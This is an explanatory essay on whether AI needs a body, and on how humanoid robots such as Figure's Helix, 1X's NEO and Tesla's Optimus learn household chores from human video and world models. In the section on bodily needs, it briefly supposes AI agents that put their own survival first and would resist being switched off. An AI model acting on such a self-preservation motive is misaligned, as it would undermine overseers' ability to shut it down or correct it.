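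Text seems to contain a fair amount of perceptual structure, because the people who wrote it had bodies and their writing reflects that. In an experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022), which Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, language models saw a few colour words paired with the numbers that specify those colours on a screen, and then had to give the numbers for other colour words. Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that a matching structure isn't grounding by itself, because it is trivially easy to find some mapping between two sets of things. Still, it is evidence against the view that passive data carry no information about what people perceive.

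This may work less well for touch and movement, since Xu and colleagues found that language models without grounding miss the sensorimotor features of words. So passive data seem to supply some grounding, but they plausibly leave out much of what people know from handling things.

Abstract ability is the clearest exception to any general rule that intelligence needs a body, since the AI systems that proved famous theorems in 2026 had none. This doesn't refute Spiegel's argument, because mathematics is more like Othello than like washing dishes. He says AGI must be able to do things like repair a car, untie a knot and prepare food, and he thinks a definition that leaves these out isn't general. But that makes his argument one about physical competence, and it gives no reason to expect a model without a body to reason badly.

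Spiegel also objects to how developers combine modalities. Contrastive training pushes matching items towards the same vector, although one picture can have many good captions and a robot can carry out one instruction with many movements. Newer methods avoid this, but still leave important details to separate decoders, which turn vectors back into text or images. Spiegel therefore doubts that the vectors amount to coherent concepts. He would use one perception system for text, pictures and video, and one action system for writing, walking and handling objects.

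Developers could do much of this without giving the model a body. A network that processes image patches and words in the same sequence already does part of it. Spiegel also objects that people developed their concepts over many thousands of years, while models copy the finished concepts, which may not teach them to form new ones. This objection is harder to answer by redesigning the network.

### Whether language comes first or last

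*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that current systems learn things in the wrong order, at least compared with people. Engineers tend to start with a language model, because text is plentiful, and add the other senses to it. This is how they build many vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a verbal instruction into a robot's movements. People choose most of the training data, and the robot acts for itself only late in training, if at all, and usually briefly.

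Children, by contrast, handle and break things before they learn the word "fragile", so they connect the word to something they already know. Someone who hears "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile" can draw on a world model of where the cup is, how to grip it, and how the speaker will feel if it breaks. Pezzulo and colleagues describe five kinds of brain circuit that support such models.

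The brain's navigation circuits are the best example of how acting might support abstract thought. As a rat explores, "place cells" in its hippocampus fire at particular locations, while "grid cells" in the nearby entorhinal cortex fire at many points that form a hexagonal pattern. Together they work as a map, which the brain updates as the animal moves. Much of the wiring seems to be there before the rat explores, and movement then aligns it with the surroundings.

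The same circuits also respond to things that aren't places. When rats held down a lever until a changing tone reached a target pitch, some of the cells fired at particular pitches. In another study, people learned how competent and popular some fictional characters were. When they later made judgements about the characters, brain scans showed a six-fold pattern, consistent with a hexagonal grid over those two qualities. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that people may think about ideas using brain mechanisms that evolved for moving through space.

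Another set of circuits deals with affordances, the actions that an object or place makes possible for a particular body. The brain prepares several competing actions at once. One visual pathway identifies possible movements, while another, together with frontal regions, helps select among them. Animals also act to create new affordances, as when a monkey walks along a branch to get within reach of a fruit.

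Brain circuits for exploration estimate how much there is to learn in a situation. When the estimate is high, the noradrenaline system raises arousal and speeds up learning. An ordinary training set has nothing like this, because the model gets the next batch of data whether or not it is useful.

Other circuits regulate the body. They infer states such as hunger and fatigue from internal signals, predict what the body will need, and correct problems through anything from sweating to buying an umbrella. The last kind of circuit separates the effects of one's own actions from other events. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to its sensory systems, which weaken the sensations the movement should produce. The sensations that still stand out probably have an outside cause, and this may partly explain how people come to feel that they caused some events and not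 others.

All this is good evidence that people acquire their world models differently from current AI, but weaker evidence that AI has to acquire them the way people do. The scans and recordings show similar activity during navigation and other tasks, but they don't establish whether a mind that had never navigated could do the other tasks. The preconfigured circuits also don't fit neatly with the idea that understanding comes from an individual's own experience, since evolution supplied some of the structure in advance. Paolo and colleagues think foundation models could give an embodied agent a starting point like the one newborns have.

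Pezzulo and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which features of biological learning are essential and which are accidents of evolution, or whether passive training will run into a fundamental limit. Active and passive learners might end up with similar representations of some things, such as space, in which case AI would represent those things as people do but learn them differently. They also concede that neuroscientists can't yet tell engineers precisely what to build. They think the biological route is most likely to matter for robots that have to interact with people, because much of human communication depends on shared movements, emotions and norms.

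### A body to keep alive

A robot can meet some of the requirements in these arguments. Its cameras and joint sensors record what happens when it moves, so it can learn from its own actions. But an animal also has to keep its body alive. Kadambi and colleagues call interacting with the outside world "external embodiment", and monitoring and controlling one's own bodily state "internal embodiment". They say that nearly all work on embodied AI concerns the external kind.

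Pezzulo and colleagues also argue that signals from inside the body aren't just another modality. An animal can tolerate wide variation in what it sees and hears, but its temperature and blood sugar must stay within narrow limits. They regard this need for stability as a source of goals. Living things have needs from the outset, and can sense from the state of their own bodies whether things are going well or badly. A robot's developers usually have to decide what counts as success and write it into the training.

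Paolo and colleagues think language models make things up because they lack a "sense of care". They want agents that prioritize their own continued existence and their ties to people, and so learn the value of truth. This is speculative. Many living things survive without caring about truth in general, and people who care a great deal about staying alive still make things up.

It is also unclear what would count as a bodily need. A robot that returns to its charger when its battery is low is regulating an internal state, which seems a bit like hunger. But a flat battery doesn't harm the model, and developers can copy the model into another robot. The battery also has little influence on what the model learns, whereas an infant's needs shape what it notices and does from birth.

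Some simpler artificial agents learn to keep simulated internal variables within limits. Kadambi and colleagues describe work in which such agents helped each other only when researchers linked the agents' internal states. Kadambi and colleagues found no one who had applied internal embodiment in the biological sense to multimodal models. A programmer chose the simpler agents' needs, so a sceptic could call those needs artificial, but animals don't choose their needs either.

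"Feeling what happens" can also mean conscious feeling. Harnad thinks GPT-4 lacks this as well as grounding, but admits that we don't know why a robot would need feelings to do everything people do. Better robots wouldn't settle that question.

Bodily needs seem most relevant to what a system does without an assigned task and to whether its emotions and motives are like ours, and less relevant to whether it can solve a problem it is given. Such needs could be dangerous, since a machine that puts its own survival first has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Kadambi and colleagues hope that internal states would make AI safer by giving it something like empathy, while Paolo and colleagues accept that embodied systems would still need oversight.

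Today's household robots don't clearly have needs of this kind, so we can't learn much from them about whether needs matter for intelligence. They are a better test of whether a model can learn physical skills from recordings of people's actions.

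## Can humanoid robots learn household work from recordings of people?

The best public evidence comes from Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots. In September 2026 it tested a model pretrained only on recordings of human activity. The robots tried to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes they had never entered, and fully succeeded in 56% of trials. An otherwise identical model without the pretraining succeeded in about 8%. The recordings clearly helped, but it is less clear how much of the work the robots learned from them, or whether people learn in a similar way.

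### From an instruction to a movement

A VLA must interpret instructions and control the robot's movements. Interpreting an instruction takes broad knowledge, which calls for a large network, and large networks are slow. But a hand closing on a glass needs new commands many times a second. Figure's *Helix* (February 2025) describes the company's first approach to this problem, which splits the work between two networks.

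The slow network, System 2, is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, pretrained on internet data. Seven to nine times a second, it condenses a camera image, the positions of the robot's wrists and fingers, and the instruction into one vector. The fast network, System 1, has only 80 million parameters. It combines that vector with newer images and joint readings to set targets for the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second, or about 25 times for each new vector. System 1 also estimates how much of the task is complete, so that the robot can stop when it finishes.

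The names come from psychologists' distinction between fast and slow thinking, but in Helix they refer to two networks running at different speeds. Figure trained both networks together, so System 2 learned to output whatever vectors helped System 1 move the robot correctly, and a person couldn't read those vectors as a plan.

Starting from a vision-language model helps because the robot inherits some of the model's knowledge. When someone asked a Helix robot to pick up "the desert item", it chose a toy cactus.

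The first Helix controlled only the upper body. Controlling the legs too is hard because lifting something changes the robot's balance, and taking a step changes what it can reach. For Helix 02, released in January 2026, Figure added a third network, System 0, which adjusts the motors 1,000 times a second and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* explains that this network learned to follow over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement, which engineers had converted to the robot's joints. It trained entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 varied copies of the environment at once.

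Suppose the robot is told to carry some bowls to the counter. System 2 turns the scene and the words into a vector. Every five milliseconds, System 1 sets new targets for all the joints, from the legs to the fingers. Every millisecond, System 0 computes how to move towards those targets without falling over. In Figure's main demonstration, a robot emptied and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes and 61 actions, closing a drawer with its hip when its hands were full.

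### Why small errors grow

Developers mostly train VLAs by imitation learning. Typically, a person performs the task by controlling the robot remotely (teleoperation), while a computer records what the robot senses and what the operator makes it do. The network then learns to predict the operator's actions. Figure used about 500 hours of such recordings for the first Helix, and used another AI model to write an instruction to fit each clip.

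Black, Brown and colleagues, in *π0.5*, which presents a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, give the usual training objective. It amounts to minimising

−log π(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*)

where *o* is what the robot senses, *ℓ* is the instruction, *a* is the next short run of movements in the recording, and π is the probability that the model gave to those movements. This is the penalty from language-model pretraining, with movements in place of the next token.

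The first Helix used a simpler penalty, which measures how far the model's output is from the recorded movement. This can fail when there are several good ways to do a task. If half the operators reached to the left of a vase and half to the right, the output with the lowest average penalty may go straight into the vase. *π0.5* uses flow matching, which starts from random numbers and refines them into one plausible movement.

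A more general problem is that demonstrations mostly show situations that a competent operator gets into. If the robot's hand drifts a centimetre from where an operator would have put it, the next image is slightly unfamiliar, so the next prediction is likely to be slightly worse, and the hand drifts further. Language models have a similar problem when they continue their own text, but a robot's mistakes, such as spilling a drink, are harder to undo than errors in text.

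For example, suppose a task takes 1,000 commands, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a slip that takes the robot outside anything in its training data. A robot that always recovers at once spends an average of 0.1 commands off course. If it never recovers, the average is about 48, because it stays off course for every command after the first slip. Doubling the length of the task doubles the average for a robot that recovers, but nearly quadruples it for one that doesn't. At 200 commands a second, 1,000 commands last five seconds, so making a bed, which takes minutes, would require tens of thousands.

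Real robots are somewhere in between, since good training data include some recoveries. The problem is also less severe in places that hardly change. Sacra's investor profile *figure ai* reports that Figure's previous robot worked ten-hour shifts over 11 months at a BMW factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and loaded more than 90,000 parts. Homes are harder because furniture and objects differ from one home to the next, and Helix 02 had relied on data from the places where it would work.

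### Pretraining on people

Figure responded by collecting recordings of people on a very large scale. Its *Introducing Index* describes a phone app that pays people to film themselves doing ordinary work, such as making beds, stocking shelves or changing a car's oil. By August 2026 its users had uploaded more than 16 million videos and earned $15 million, and the app was receiving 30 minutes of video every second.

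Software rejects poor recordings, and human analysts check for people trying to cheat the filters. The system then discards clips that are too similar to earlier ones, adjusts the mix of tasks, and adds text captions. A thousand hours of Index contain 373 tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments, an average of almost nine hours per environment.

Helix 2.5, which Figure tested in September, reportedly began with random parameters and was pretrained only on Index. Tencent Technology's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* contrasts it with Helix 02, which began as a vision-language model. After pretraining, Figure fine-tuned three versions of Helix 2.5, one for each chore, on task data from other locations.

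This partly answers the criticism that robot developers start with language and add the physical world later. But the pretraining is still passive, like the experience of the kittens that rode in the carousel.

### The 30-home test

Brett Adcock (2026), Figure's founder, announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and posted four hours of video from them. Before each trial, people threw toys over the floor and furniture, dropped towels in crumpled heaps, or messed up the bed. The robot used each home's own sofa, bed and folding surface. Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a detailed Korean account, gives these results:

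| Chore | Requirement for success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying | All 13–15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Towels | All four folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Bed | Both pillows and both duvet corners at the top of the bed, duvet flat | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Total | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

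Trials earned no partial credit, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. The robot had one minute for each toy, each pillow and each side of the duvet, and three minutes for each towel. Figure's text gives the lower total as 9%, but 35 out of 420 is 8.3%, so the text slightly understates the improvement.

All-or-nothing scoring lowers these percentages considerably. If each of 14 toys were an independent attempt, a 40% chance of collecting them all would mean a success rate of about 94% per toy. For the model without pretraining, 5% would mean about 81% per toy. The attempts aren't independent, since a toy behind the sofa is harder to collect than one in the middle of the floor. Still, the robots were probably much better at individual actions than the totals suggest, and the gap between the two models was probably smaller at that level.

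Figure calls the test "zero-shot", which here means that the homes and objects were new. An AI model and then human reviewers checked that the test's toys, towels and bedding didn't appear in the task data. But the chores were not new, since Figure had fine-tuned a model for each one, and Index includes people making beds and folding laundry. No chore in the test made up more than 1.9% of the pretraining data, but the dataset is so large that 1.9% of a single day's uploads, at August's rate, would be about 820 hours.

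Figure also ran the test itself, and it had a lot to gain from a good result. ifanr's *Figure 让机器人第一次「空手」进陌生人家* (2026) calls the evaluation blind but doesn't explain who was unaware of what. If the judges didn't know which model was controlling the robot, the comparison between the two models would be considerably more trustworthy, but the choice of homes could still be biased. A Chinese reporter who watched the videos thought the homes looked like 30 well-lit show homes.

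Adcock and a colleague emphasised that the robot had succeeded at least once in every home. This adds little, because the average home had 14 trials, and a robot that succeeds 56% of the time will almost never fail 14 in a row.

### What caused the improvement?

The two models in the table had the same architecture, task data and training settings, so pretraining is the likely reason for the gap. But the comparison doesn't show that recordings of people are the best kind of pretraining, because the other model began with random parameters and saw only the task data. Developers usually begin with a vision-language model, so finding out whether Index is better than internet data would require fine-tuning such a model on the same chores and testing it in the same homes.

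Figure's comparison with Helix 02 comes closer. Helix 2.5 used half as much task data as a Helix 02 model doing the same chore and roughly matched its success rate. It did this in 30 new homes, while Helix 02 had trained on data from the site of its test. This is impressive if it holds up, but the two models differed in several ways, so we can't attribute the whole reduction in task data to Index.

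Figure also trained four models on increasing amounts of Index, the largest eight times the smallest. With each doubling, the models made smaller errors in predicting the robot's next action. The first three results predicted the fourth to within 0.54% of the total change. Figure compares this to the scaling laws of language models, which let developers forecast how much a model will improve with more training.

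But the predictable improvement was in predicting actions, and compounding errors make it hard to convert that into completed chores. If success per toy rose from 94% to 97%, success on the whole room would rise from about 40% to 65%. But if the remaining failures came mostly from situations missing from the recordings, the same fall in average prediction error might hardly help.

GeekPark's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports two criticisms of the 56% result from people at rival companies. Tony Zhao of Sunday Robotics, which also makes a household robot, said that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. Sunday's own system had succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts at folding clothes, but each attempt involved only one garment, so that figure isn't directly comparable with the 56%. Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded the motion-control company Synapticon,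 argued that the failures proved imitation learning doesn't generalise, because a system that generalises would work every time in a new place.

Zhao is right that a robot that fails this often can't be left alone in a home. Ensslen's conclusion doesn't follow, because a robot could fail just as often in a home it knows, and then its problem would be reliability. Helix 02 did about equally well in familiar settings, which suggests this may be the case. It would be better to test Helix 2.5 in the homes that supplied its task data. If it succeeded there 95% of the time, Ensslen would have a strong case.

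### When can robots use human recordings?

Physical Intelligence had already put a robot in unfamiliar homes. Its π0.5 model controls arms on a mobile base and can spend 10 to 15 minutes cleaning a new kitchen or bedroom. It first outputs the next step in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then the movements for it. Only about 400 hours of its training data came from mobile robots in real homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including other kinds of robot and captioned pictures from the web.

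Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether π0.5 could also learn from people. They recorded video from the viewpoint of the person doing the task, using a head camera and sometimes wrist cameras. Software reconstructed the head's motion and the positions of 17 points on each hand. The researchers used these points to calculate how a robot's hand would have moved, then trained π0.5 on the result as though it came from another type of robot.

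For each task, the human recordings contained something that the robot data lacked, such as an unfamiliar home or a new rule:

| Task | New in the human recordings | Score without them | Score with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | The objects | 53% | 63% |
| Putting eggs in cartons | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

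Three to five hours of human recordings per task were enough to produce these gains, but only in a model that had already trained on varied data. When Kareer and colleagues cut down the range of robots, places and tasks in the pretraining, the benefit of human video shrank or disappeared. They also looked at the network's internal vectors. Without pretraining, human and robot data formed separate clusters, and the clusters overlapped more as the pretraining became more varied. The model had apparently come to treat a hand and a gripper as two ways of doing the same thing. (This is a likeness between two kinds of data inside one network, and doesn't mean that the network represents the task as a person does.)

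Helix 2.5 seems to contradict this, because it learned from people before it saw any robot data. Both results could hold if Index supplies the necessary variety by itself, or if robot data is needed with a few hours of human video but not with a huge dataset. Learning from people may also be easier for humanoids, since they see from about the same height and have similar limbs. Figure's *Project Go-Big* made that argument when it reported that an earlier model had learned to walk through cluttered homes from egocentric human video alone. But walking directions are much simpler than finger movements.

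### Touch and the amount of data

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot-vacuum company iRobot, argued in a 2025 essay that humanoids won't become dexterous by learning from videos of people, because video leaves out touch. People rely on touch more than they notice. For example, someone with numb fingertips struggles to light a match even though they can see it.

Figure's robots do have some sense of touch. Helix 02 uses readings from palm cameras and from fingertip sensors that detect a force of three grams, about the weight of a paperclip. In demonstrations it took a single pill out of an organiser and pushed 5 ml from a syringe.

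That gives the robot touch when it acts, but Index still consists of video. Video shows where a hand went, but often not how hard it pressed. Kareer and colleagues couldn't even reliably judge from video how far a person's hand was open, so their model learned when to open and close its gripper from robot data only. Video can supply a large part of the skill, as Figure claims, but Brooks may be right that it isn't enough.

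The 30-home test doesn't settle the question, because toys, towels and bedding can be handled roughly. A robot can squeeze a towel much too hard and still fold it. Zhao earlier asked why Figure showed Helix 02 handling only plastic dishes, and Adcock responded with a video of it handling glass. A count of successes and breakages in unfamiliar kitchens would be more informative.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, raised a different objection in *Science Robotics* in 2025. A person would need roughly 100,000 years to read the text that a large language model trains on, and robots have far less data than that. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots useful now, then gathering data from them as they work.

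By September, Index was receiving 35 minutes of video a second, or about 5.8 years of video a day. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of video would take about 48 years. Figure plans to increase collection a hundredfold. At 100 times August's rate, collecting that much would take about seven months.

The comparison favors Figure because it counts uploads before filtering and because an hour of folding laundry probably contains less variety than an hour of reading. Even so, lack of data is a weaker objection than it was in 2025. The more serious question is whether this kind of data contains the missing information, such as force, at all.

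### Learning a task and copying its movements

Helix 2.5 adapts the robot's movements to the situation rather than simply replaying recorded ones. A recording from one bedroom would be useless in another with a higher bed and less space beside it. Figure reports that the robot steps back when it is badly placed, or walks round to the other side of the bed. Zhidx's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a video in which the robot failed to grasp the last object on the floor and tried again from another angle.

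The egg experiment is probably the best evidence that a robot can learn more than movements from people. The robot data showed how to put eggs in cartons but not how to sort them, and without the human videos the robot placed them more or less at random, so it learned to sort by colour from people. But it needed five hours of recordings to reach 78%, while a person could learn the rule from one sentence or from watching a few eggs being sorted.

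The imitation penalty also doesn't depend on whether the towel ends up folded. A harmless departure from the recorded movement can receive as large a penalty as one that drops the towel. People who learn a chore by watching usually have some idea of what it is for, so they can ignore how the other person stood and find their own way of doing it. A network might learn the purpose from thousands of varied examples, because they all end with a folded towel, but its training doesn't directly test whether it has.

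GeekPark reports that some roboticists are more struck by how GPT-6 approaches a robot task it wasn't trained on. The model works out the goal from context, tries something, and corrects itself based on the result. That sounds closer to how a person would do it, although GPT-6 is slower and less steady than a VLA on a chore the VLA has been trained on.

Helix 2.5 can correct a bad grasp during a trial, but it doesn't learn from the correction. Figure kept each model's parameters fixed for the whole test, so the robot's work in earlier homes couldn't improve its skill in later ones. A person who had just made beds in 29 unfamiliar homes would be better at it in the thirtieth.

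## Can robots learn by predicting and practising?

People learn chores partly by copying others, but they can also often predict how a movement will turn out, and they improve with practice. Two companies want humanoid robots to do the same. 1X, a Norwegian-American firm, has built a controller that generates a video of its robot doing a task and then works out movements to match. Tesla wants thousands of its Optimus robots to practise and pool what they learn. 1X has published test results, but most of what Tesla has announced is still a plan.

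### From an imagined video to a movement

A VLA goes directly from an image and an instruction to a movement. The controller that 1X (2026) described in January for its home robot, NEO, adds a video in between:

1. NEO receives a written instruction, such as "pull tissue", and takes a picture of the scene.
2. A video model with 14 billion parameters generates five seconds of video, starting from that picture, in which NEO does the task.
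3. Another network, called an inverse dynamics model, compares frames that are eight frames apart and estimates which movements would take the robot from one to the other.
4. NEO makes those movements.

In symbols, with *o* for what the robot senses, *ℓ* for the instruction and *a* for the movement, 1X splits the VLA's problem in two:

P(*v* | *o*, *ℓ*) × P(*a* | *v*)

where *v* is the imagined video. A network can learn to generate *v* from ordinary videos, which are plentiful, because that doesn't require knowing what any robot's motors were doing. Learning to get from *v* to *a* does require motor recordings, but the robot can be doing anything in them, including moving at random.

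1X took the video model, which was already trained on web video, and trained it further on 900 hours of first-person video of people. The model could then depict people handling objects, but it depicted NEO poorly. 1X next used 70 hours of robot data to adapt it to NEO's appearance and joints. About 98.5% of those recordings showed NEO picking things up or putting them down. 1X trained the inverse dynamics model on 400 hours of robot data, including some in which the robot performed no meaningful task.

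1X contrasts this with the tens of thousands of hours of robot data that it thinks VLAs need. But Figure trained the first Helix on about 500 hours, which isn't much more than 1X's total. The advantage is mostly in the kind of data, since the 400 hours didn't have to show a skilled operator doing something useful.

1X had NEO attempt eight tasks 30 times each. NEO succeeded at least once at six of them: grabbing chips, steaming a shirt, ironing a shirt, scrubbing a dish, and tasks involving a sliding door and a watering can. It failed every attempt at pouring cereal and drawing a smiley face. Its true success rate on each of those two tasks could still be a few per cent, but is unlikely to be much above 10%.

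NEO's own recordings probably didn't teach it to iron, because ironing is very different from picking things up and putting them down. To find out what did, 1X trained one version without the egocentric video, and another without either the video or the detailed captions a vision-language model had written for the training clips. All the versions did about equally well at grabbing chips, a task similar to those in the robot data. Only the full version ever succeeded at scrubbing a dish, and the others misinterpreted the instruction. This fits the finding of Kareer and colleagues that human video helps most with whatever the robot data lacks. 1X acknowledges that it didn't blind these comparisons.

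### Why a convincing video can still fail

Video models learn to produce footage that looks right, but the movement in it may not work. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* describes a video that Google's Veo 3.1 generated from a single picture of a robot arm near a toaster. The arm was supposed to push the lever and then pick up an orange. The motion was smooth and the steps came in the right order, but the lever never went all the way down, and the arm's pinching gripper turned into a hand with four fingers.

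1X says its training greatly reduces errors like these, but the videos still tend to show success more often than the robot achieves it. Depth is a particular problem because the model learned mostly from footage shot with one camera. In a single picture, a hand touching a cup can look almost the same as a hand two centimetres in front of it. As a result, the robot grasps the cup in the video, but its real hand stops short or goes too far.

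The model can also be wrong about how objects work. In an example from 1X (2025), an earlier model trained on little air fryer data predicted that pulling out the tray would drag the whole appliance off the counter. More recordings of air fryers largely fixed this, but the model still made poor predictions about objects that weren't in its training data, such as a plant.

One possible remedy is to generate several videos and use the best. 1X tried this on pulling a tissue from a box, and NEO's success rate rose from 30% with one video to 45% with eight to choose from. 1X doesn't state how many attempts it made. If NEO made 20 attempts with each method, it succeeded six times with one video and nine times with eight, a difference that could easily be luck.

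Even if the improvement is real, it is smaller than one might expect. If each video had an independent 30% chance of leading to success, and the judge could always tell which ones would work, choosing from eight videos would succeed about 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸). The gap between 94% and the observed 45% suggests that many failures either don't show in the video or affect all eight videos alike. 1X found that obviously bad videos almost never led to success, so choosing between videos can remove those cases, but it can't correct a depth error that isn't visible in the video.

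The controller is also open-loop, so NEO carries out the whole movement without using new images to correct it. If the tissue box slides when NEO touches it, the hand continues to where the tissue would have been. A VLA can also drift off course, but it gets new images as it moves.

1X can't easily solve this by making NEO look more often, because the video model takes 11 seconds to generate five seconds of video, and extracting the movements takes another second. A one-minute chore would need 12 videos, so NEO would stand still for almost two and a half minutes if it stopped to generate each one. 1X lists faster generation and replanning during a task as future work.

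### Predicting what an action will do

The January model predicts what a task would look like if it went well, but not what would happen if NEO made a particular movement. People make that second kind of prediction when they decide not to put a heavy box on a flimsy shelf.

1X's 2025 model predicted how a robot's actions would change its environment, which makes it closer to a world model in the full sense. Given the same starting scene and four different sequences of movements, it generated four futures, in which the robot NEO grabbed a mug, wiped the counter, stepped backwards or played an imaginary guitar. The company used the model to compare controllers without running every one on a real robot. By 1X's calculation, if one controller really succeeds 15 percentage points more often than another, a world model that is 70% accurate can identify the better one 90% of the time.

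A robot can also use such predictions to choose its actions. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, does this without generating pictures. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of internet video to predict vectors that summarise hidden parts of each clip. Meta then used less than 62 hours of robot data to train a version that predicts how a movement will change the vectors.

To use it, a person supplies a picture of the goal, such as a cup in its new position, and the network turns this into a vector too. A program then tries out many candidate movements inside the model and picks the one with the smallest value of

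| predicted vector after the movement − goal vector |

The robot makes that movement, takes a new picture and repeats the search, so it can detect if the cup has slipped. The model's predictions leave out most visual detail, so it doesn't have to predict the pattern on the wallpaper.

This method requires someone to provide the goal picture, and the program has to evaluate many movements for every one the robot makes. Distance from the goal can also be misleading. For example, a robot that has to put a cup in a closed drawer must first open the drawer, which may make the scene look less like the goal picture, where the cup is inside and the drawer is closed again. A search that looks only one movement ahead could therefore get stuck.

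### World-action models

During 2026 many robotics researchers turned to world-action models. These are robot controllers that start from a pretrained video or world model and predict both how the scene will change and what the robot should do. 1X's January controller fits this description, although newer ones work quite differently.

NVIDIA attributes the interest to a weakness of VLAs. A vision-language model may be good at identifying a red mug, but developers have to use scarce robot data to train it to move one, and this extra training can damage what it had already learned. A video model's training data already includes many examples of hands lifting mugs. A movement may also be easier to work out from a picture of the desired result than from an instruction alone.

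NVIDIA develops world-action models, so it has an interest in their success, but its article is fairly cautious. The author presents these advantages as hypotheses, says that clean, matched comparisons with VLAs don't exist yet, and predicts that the best design will probably combine the two approaches.

LingBot-VA 2.0, from Ant Group's robotics company Robbyant, shows how much the design has changed since January. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* that ordinary video generators are a poor starting point. Generators learn to reproduce appearance, which isn't the same as learning what matters for control. They also produce a whole clip at once, so earlier frames can depend on later ones, but a robot can't use information from the future. Developers can fine-tune a generator to predict frames only from earlier ones, but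 this may erode what it learned from the web. The team therefore trained its model from scratch to predict this way.

In June 2026, 1X's World Model Lab made the broader claim that fine-tuning will not lead to AGI. This appears to apply to 1X's own January controller, which is a fine-tuned video generator. Zhang and colleagues' argument is narrower and easier to test, because researchers could train two robot controllers on the same data, one from scratch and one from a video generator, and compare them.

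Their most interesting idea is a way to learn about actions from videos that contain no record of anyone's movements. One network looks at two successive moments and compresses the change between them into a short vector. Another network uses that vector to reconstruct the later moment from the earlier one:

*z*(later) ≈ *K* × *z*(earlier) + *d*

Here *z* is the network's summary of the picture, and both *K* and *d* come from the short vector. *K* moves information from one part of the picture to another, as when a cup slides to the left. *d* adds changes that don't come from movement, such as a light coming on. The vector is too short to hold the whole later picture, so it has to hold mainly what changed.

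This gives the model something like a description of an action for every moment of every video. But the vector may also describe changes that aren't part of the action, such as a curtain blowing in the wind while someone folds a towel. The brain can tell its own actions from other changes partly because it has a copy of each command it sends to the muscles, as Pezzulo and colleagues explain. A network trained on videos of people has no such copy until it trains on a robot's own movements.

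LingBot-VA 2.0 also addresses the two problems that limited NEO in January. It predicts the next few moments while the robot is still moving, so the robot doesn't have to wait. Each new prediction starts from the latest camera image instead of the model's earlier predictions, so errors are less likely to build up. The robot can receive up to 225 commands a second, and a separate vision-language model updates the current step of the task about twice a second.

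According to Zhang and colleagues, the model can adapt to a new task with 10 to 15 demonstrations and substantially outperforms π0.5. A person might need only one demonstration to learn how a drawer opens, but 15 is still few for a robot. The comparison is less favourable if you count pretraining, which used web-scale images and video.

Predicting what comes next and correcting the prediction with new sensory input is somewhat human-like. But, as with Helix 2.5, these corrections don't change the network's parameters, so the robot would have to learn from practice to predict better next time.

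### NEO's operators

1X hopes that NEO will eventually learn this way. 1X says the controller doesn't have to be good at a task at first, because any success rate above zero gives the robot something to improve on. Reinforcement learning does work roughly like this, by making the movements that led to success more likely. A robot that succeeds 30% of the time can learn from those successes, but one that never succeeds has none to learn from, so the failures at pouring and drawing matter more than they would for a controller that learns from demonstrations.

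This kind of self-improvement was still an aim in January. NEO relies heavily on people for difficult chores. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) describes an "Expert Mode" in which the owner schedules a chore and a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset does it by controlling the robot remotely. NEO's software then trains on the recording. Out of the box, the robot is supposed to open doors, fetch things and switch on lights by itself.

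A *Wall Street Journal* reporter spent a day with NEO and saw it load forks into a dishwasher, wipe a table, fold a sweater and fetch water from the fridge, all under an operator's control. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said that operators will do much of the work at first, and that early customers must accept that an employee may see into their homes. Operators can connect only with the owner's permission and at the agreed time, and owners can put rooms off limits or have people blurred in the operator's view.

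NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month. In July, Mielnik (2026) expected it to reach American homes at the end of 2026 (*Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*). It is unclear whether any customer has received one.

A video of NEO doing housework is weak evidence of what its AI can do unless 1X states who was controlling the robot. The January tests are better evidence because the controller produced the movements. But each attempt was a short action, much less than cleaning a kitchen requires.

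### Tesla's plan for robots to practise

Tesla has made practice central to its plans for Optimus, which it wants to work first in factories and later more widely. In July, PYMNTS's *Tesla Says Optimus Is the First Robot That Learns by Watching* (2026) reported Tesla's claim that Optimus would be the first humanoid to learn work without anyone programming it. The word "first" is doubtful, because Figure had already reported a robot that learned to walk through homes from human video alone.

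On 21 October Tesla announced that it had started making Optimus on its high-volume line in Fremont, California. *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) quotes the company's statement that these are the first robots it has built to production quality. Tesla designed the line to make a million robots a year, but that capacity doesn't show how many exist. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) notes that Tesla's quarterly report gave no figures for Optimus output, orders or revenue. A Chinese news report in November put production at hundreds a week, but gave no source.

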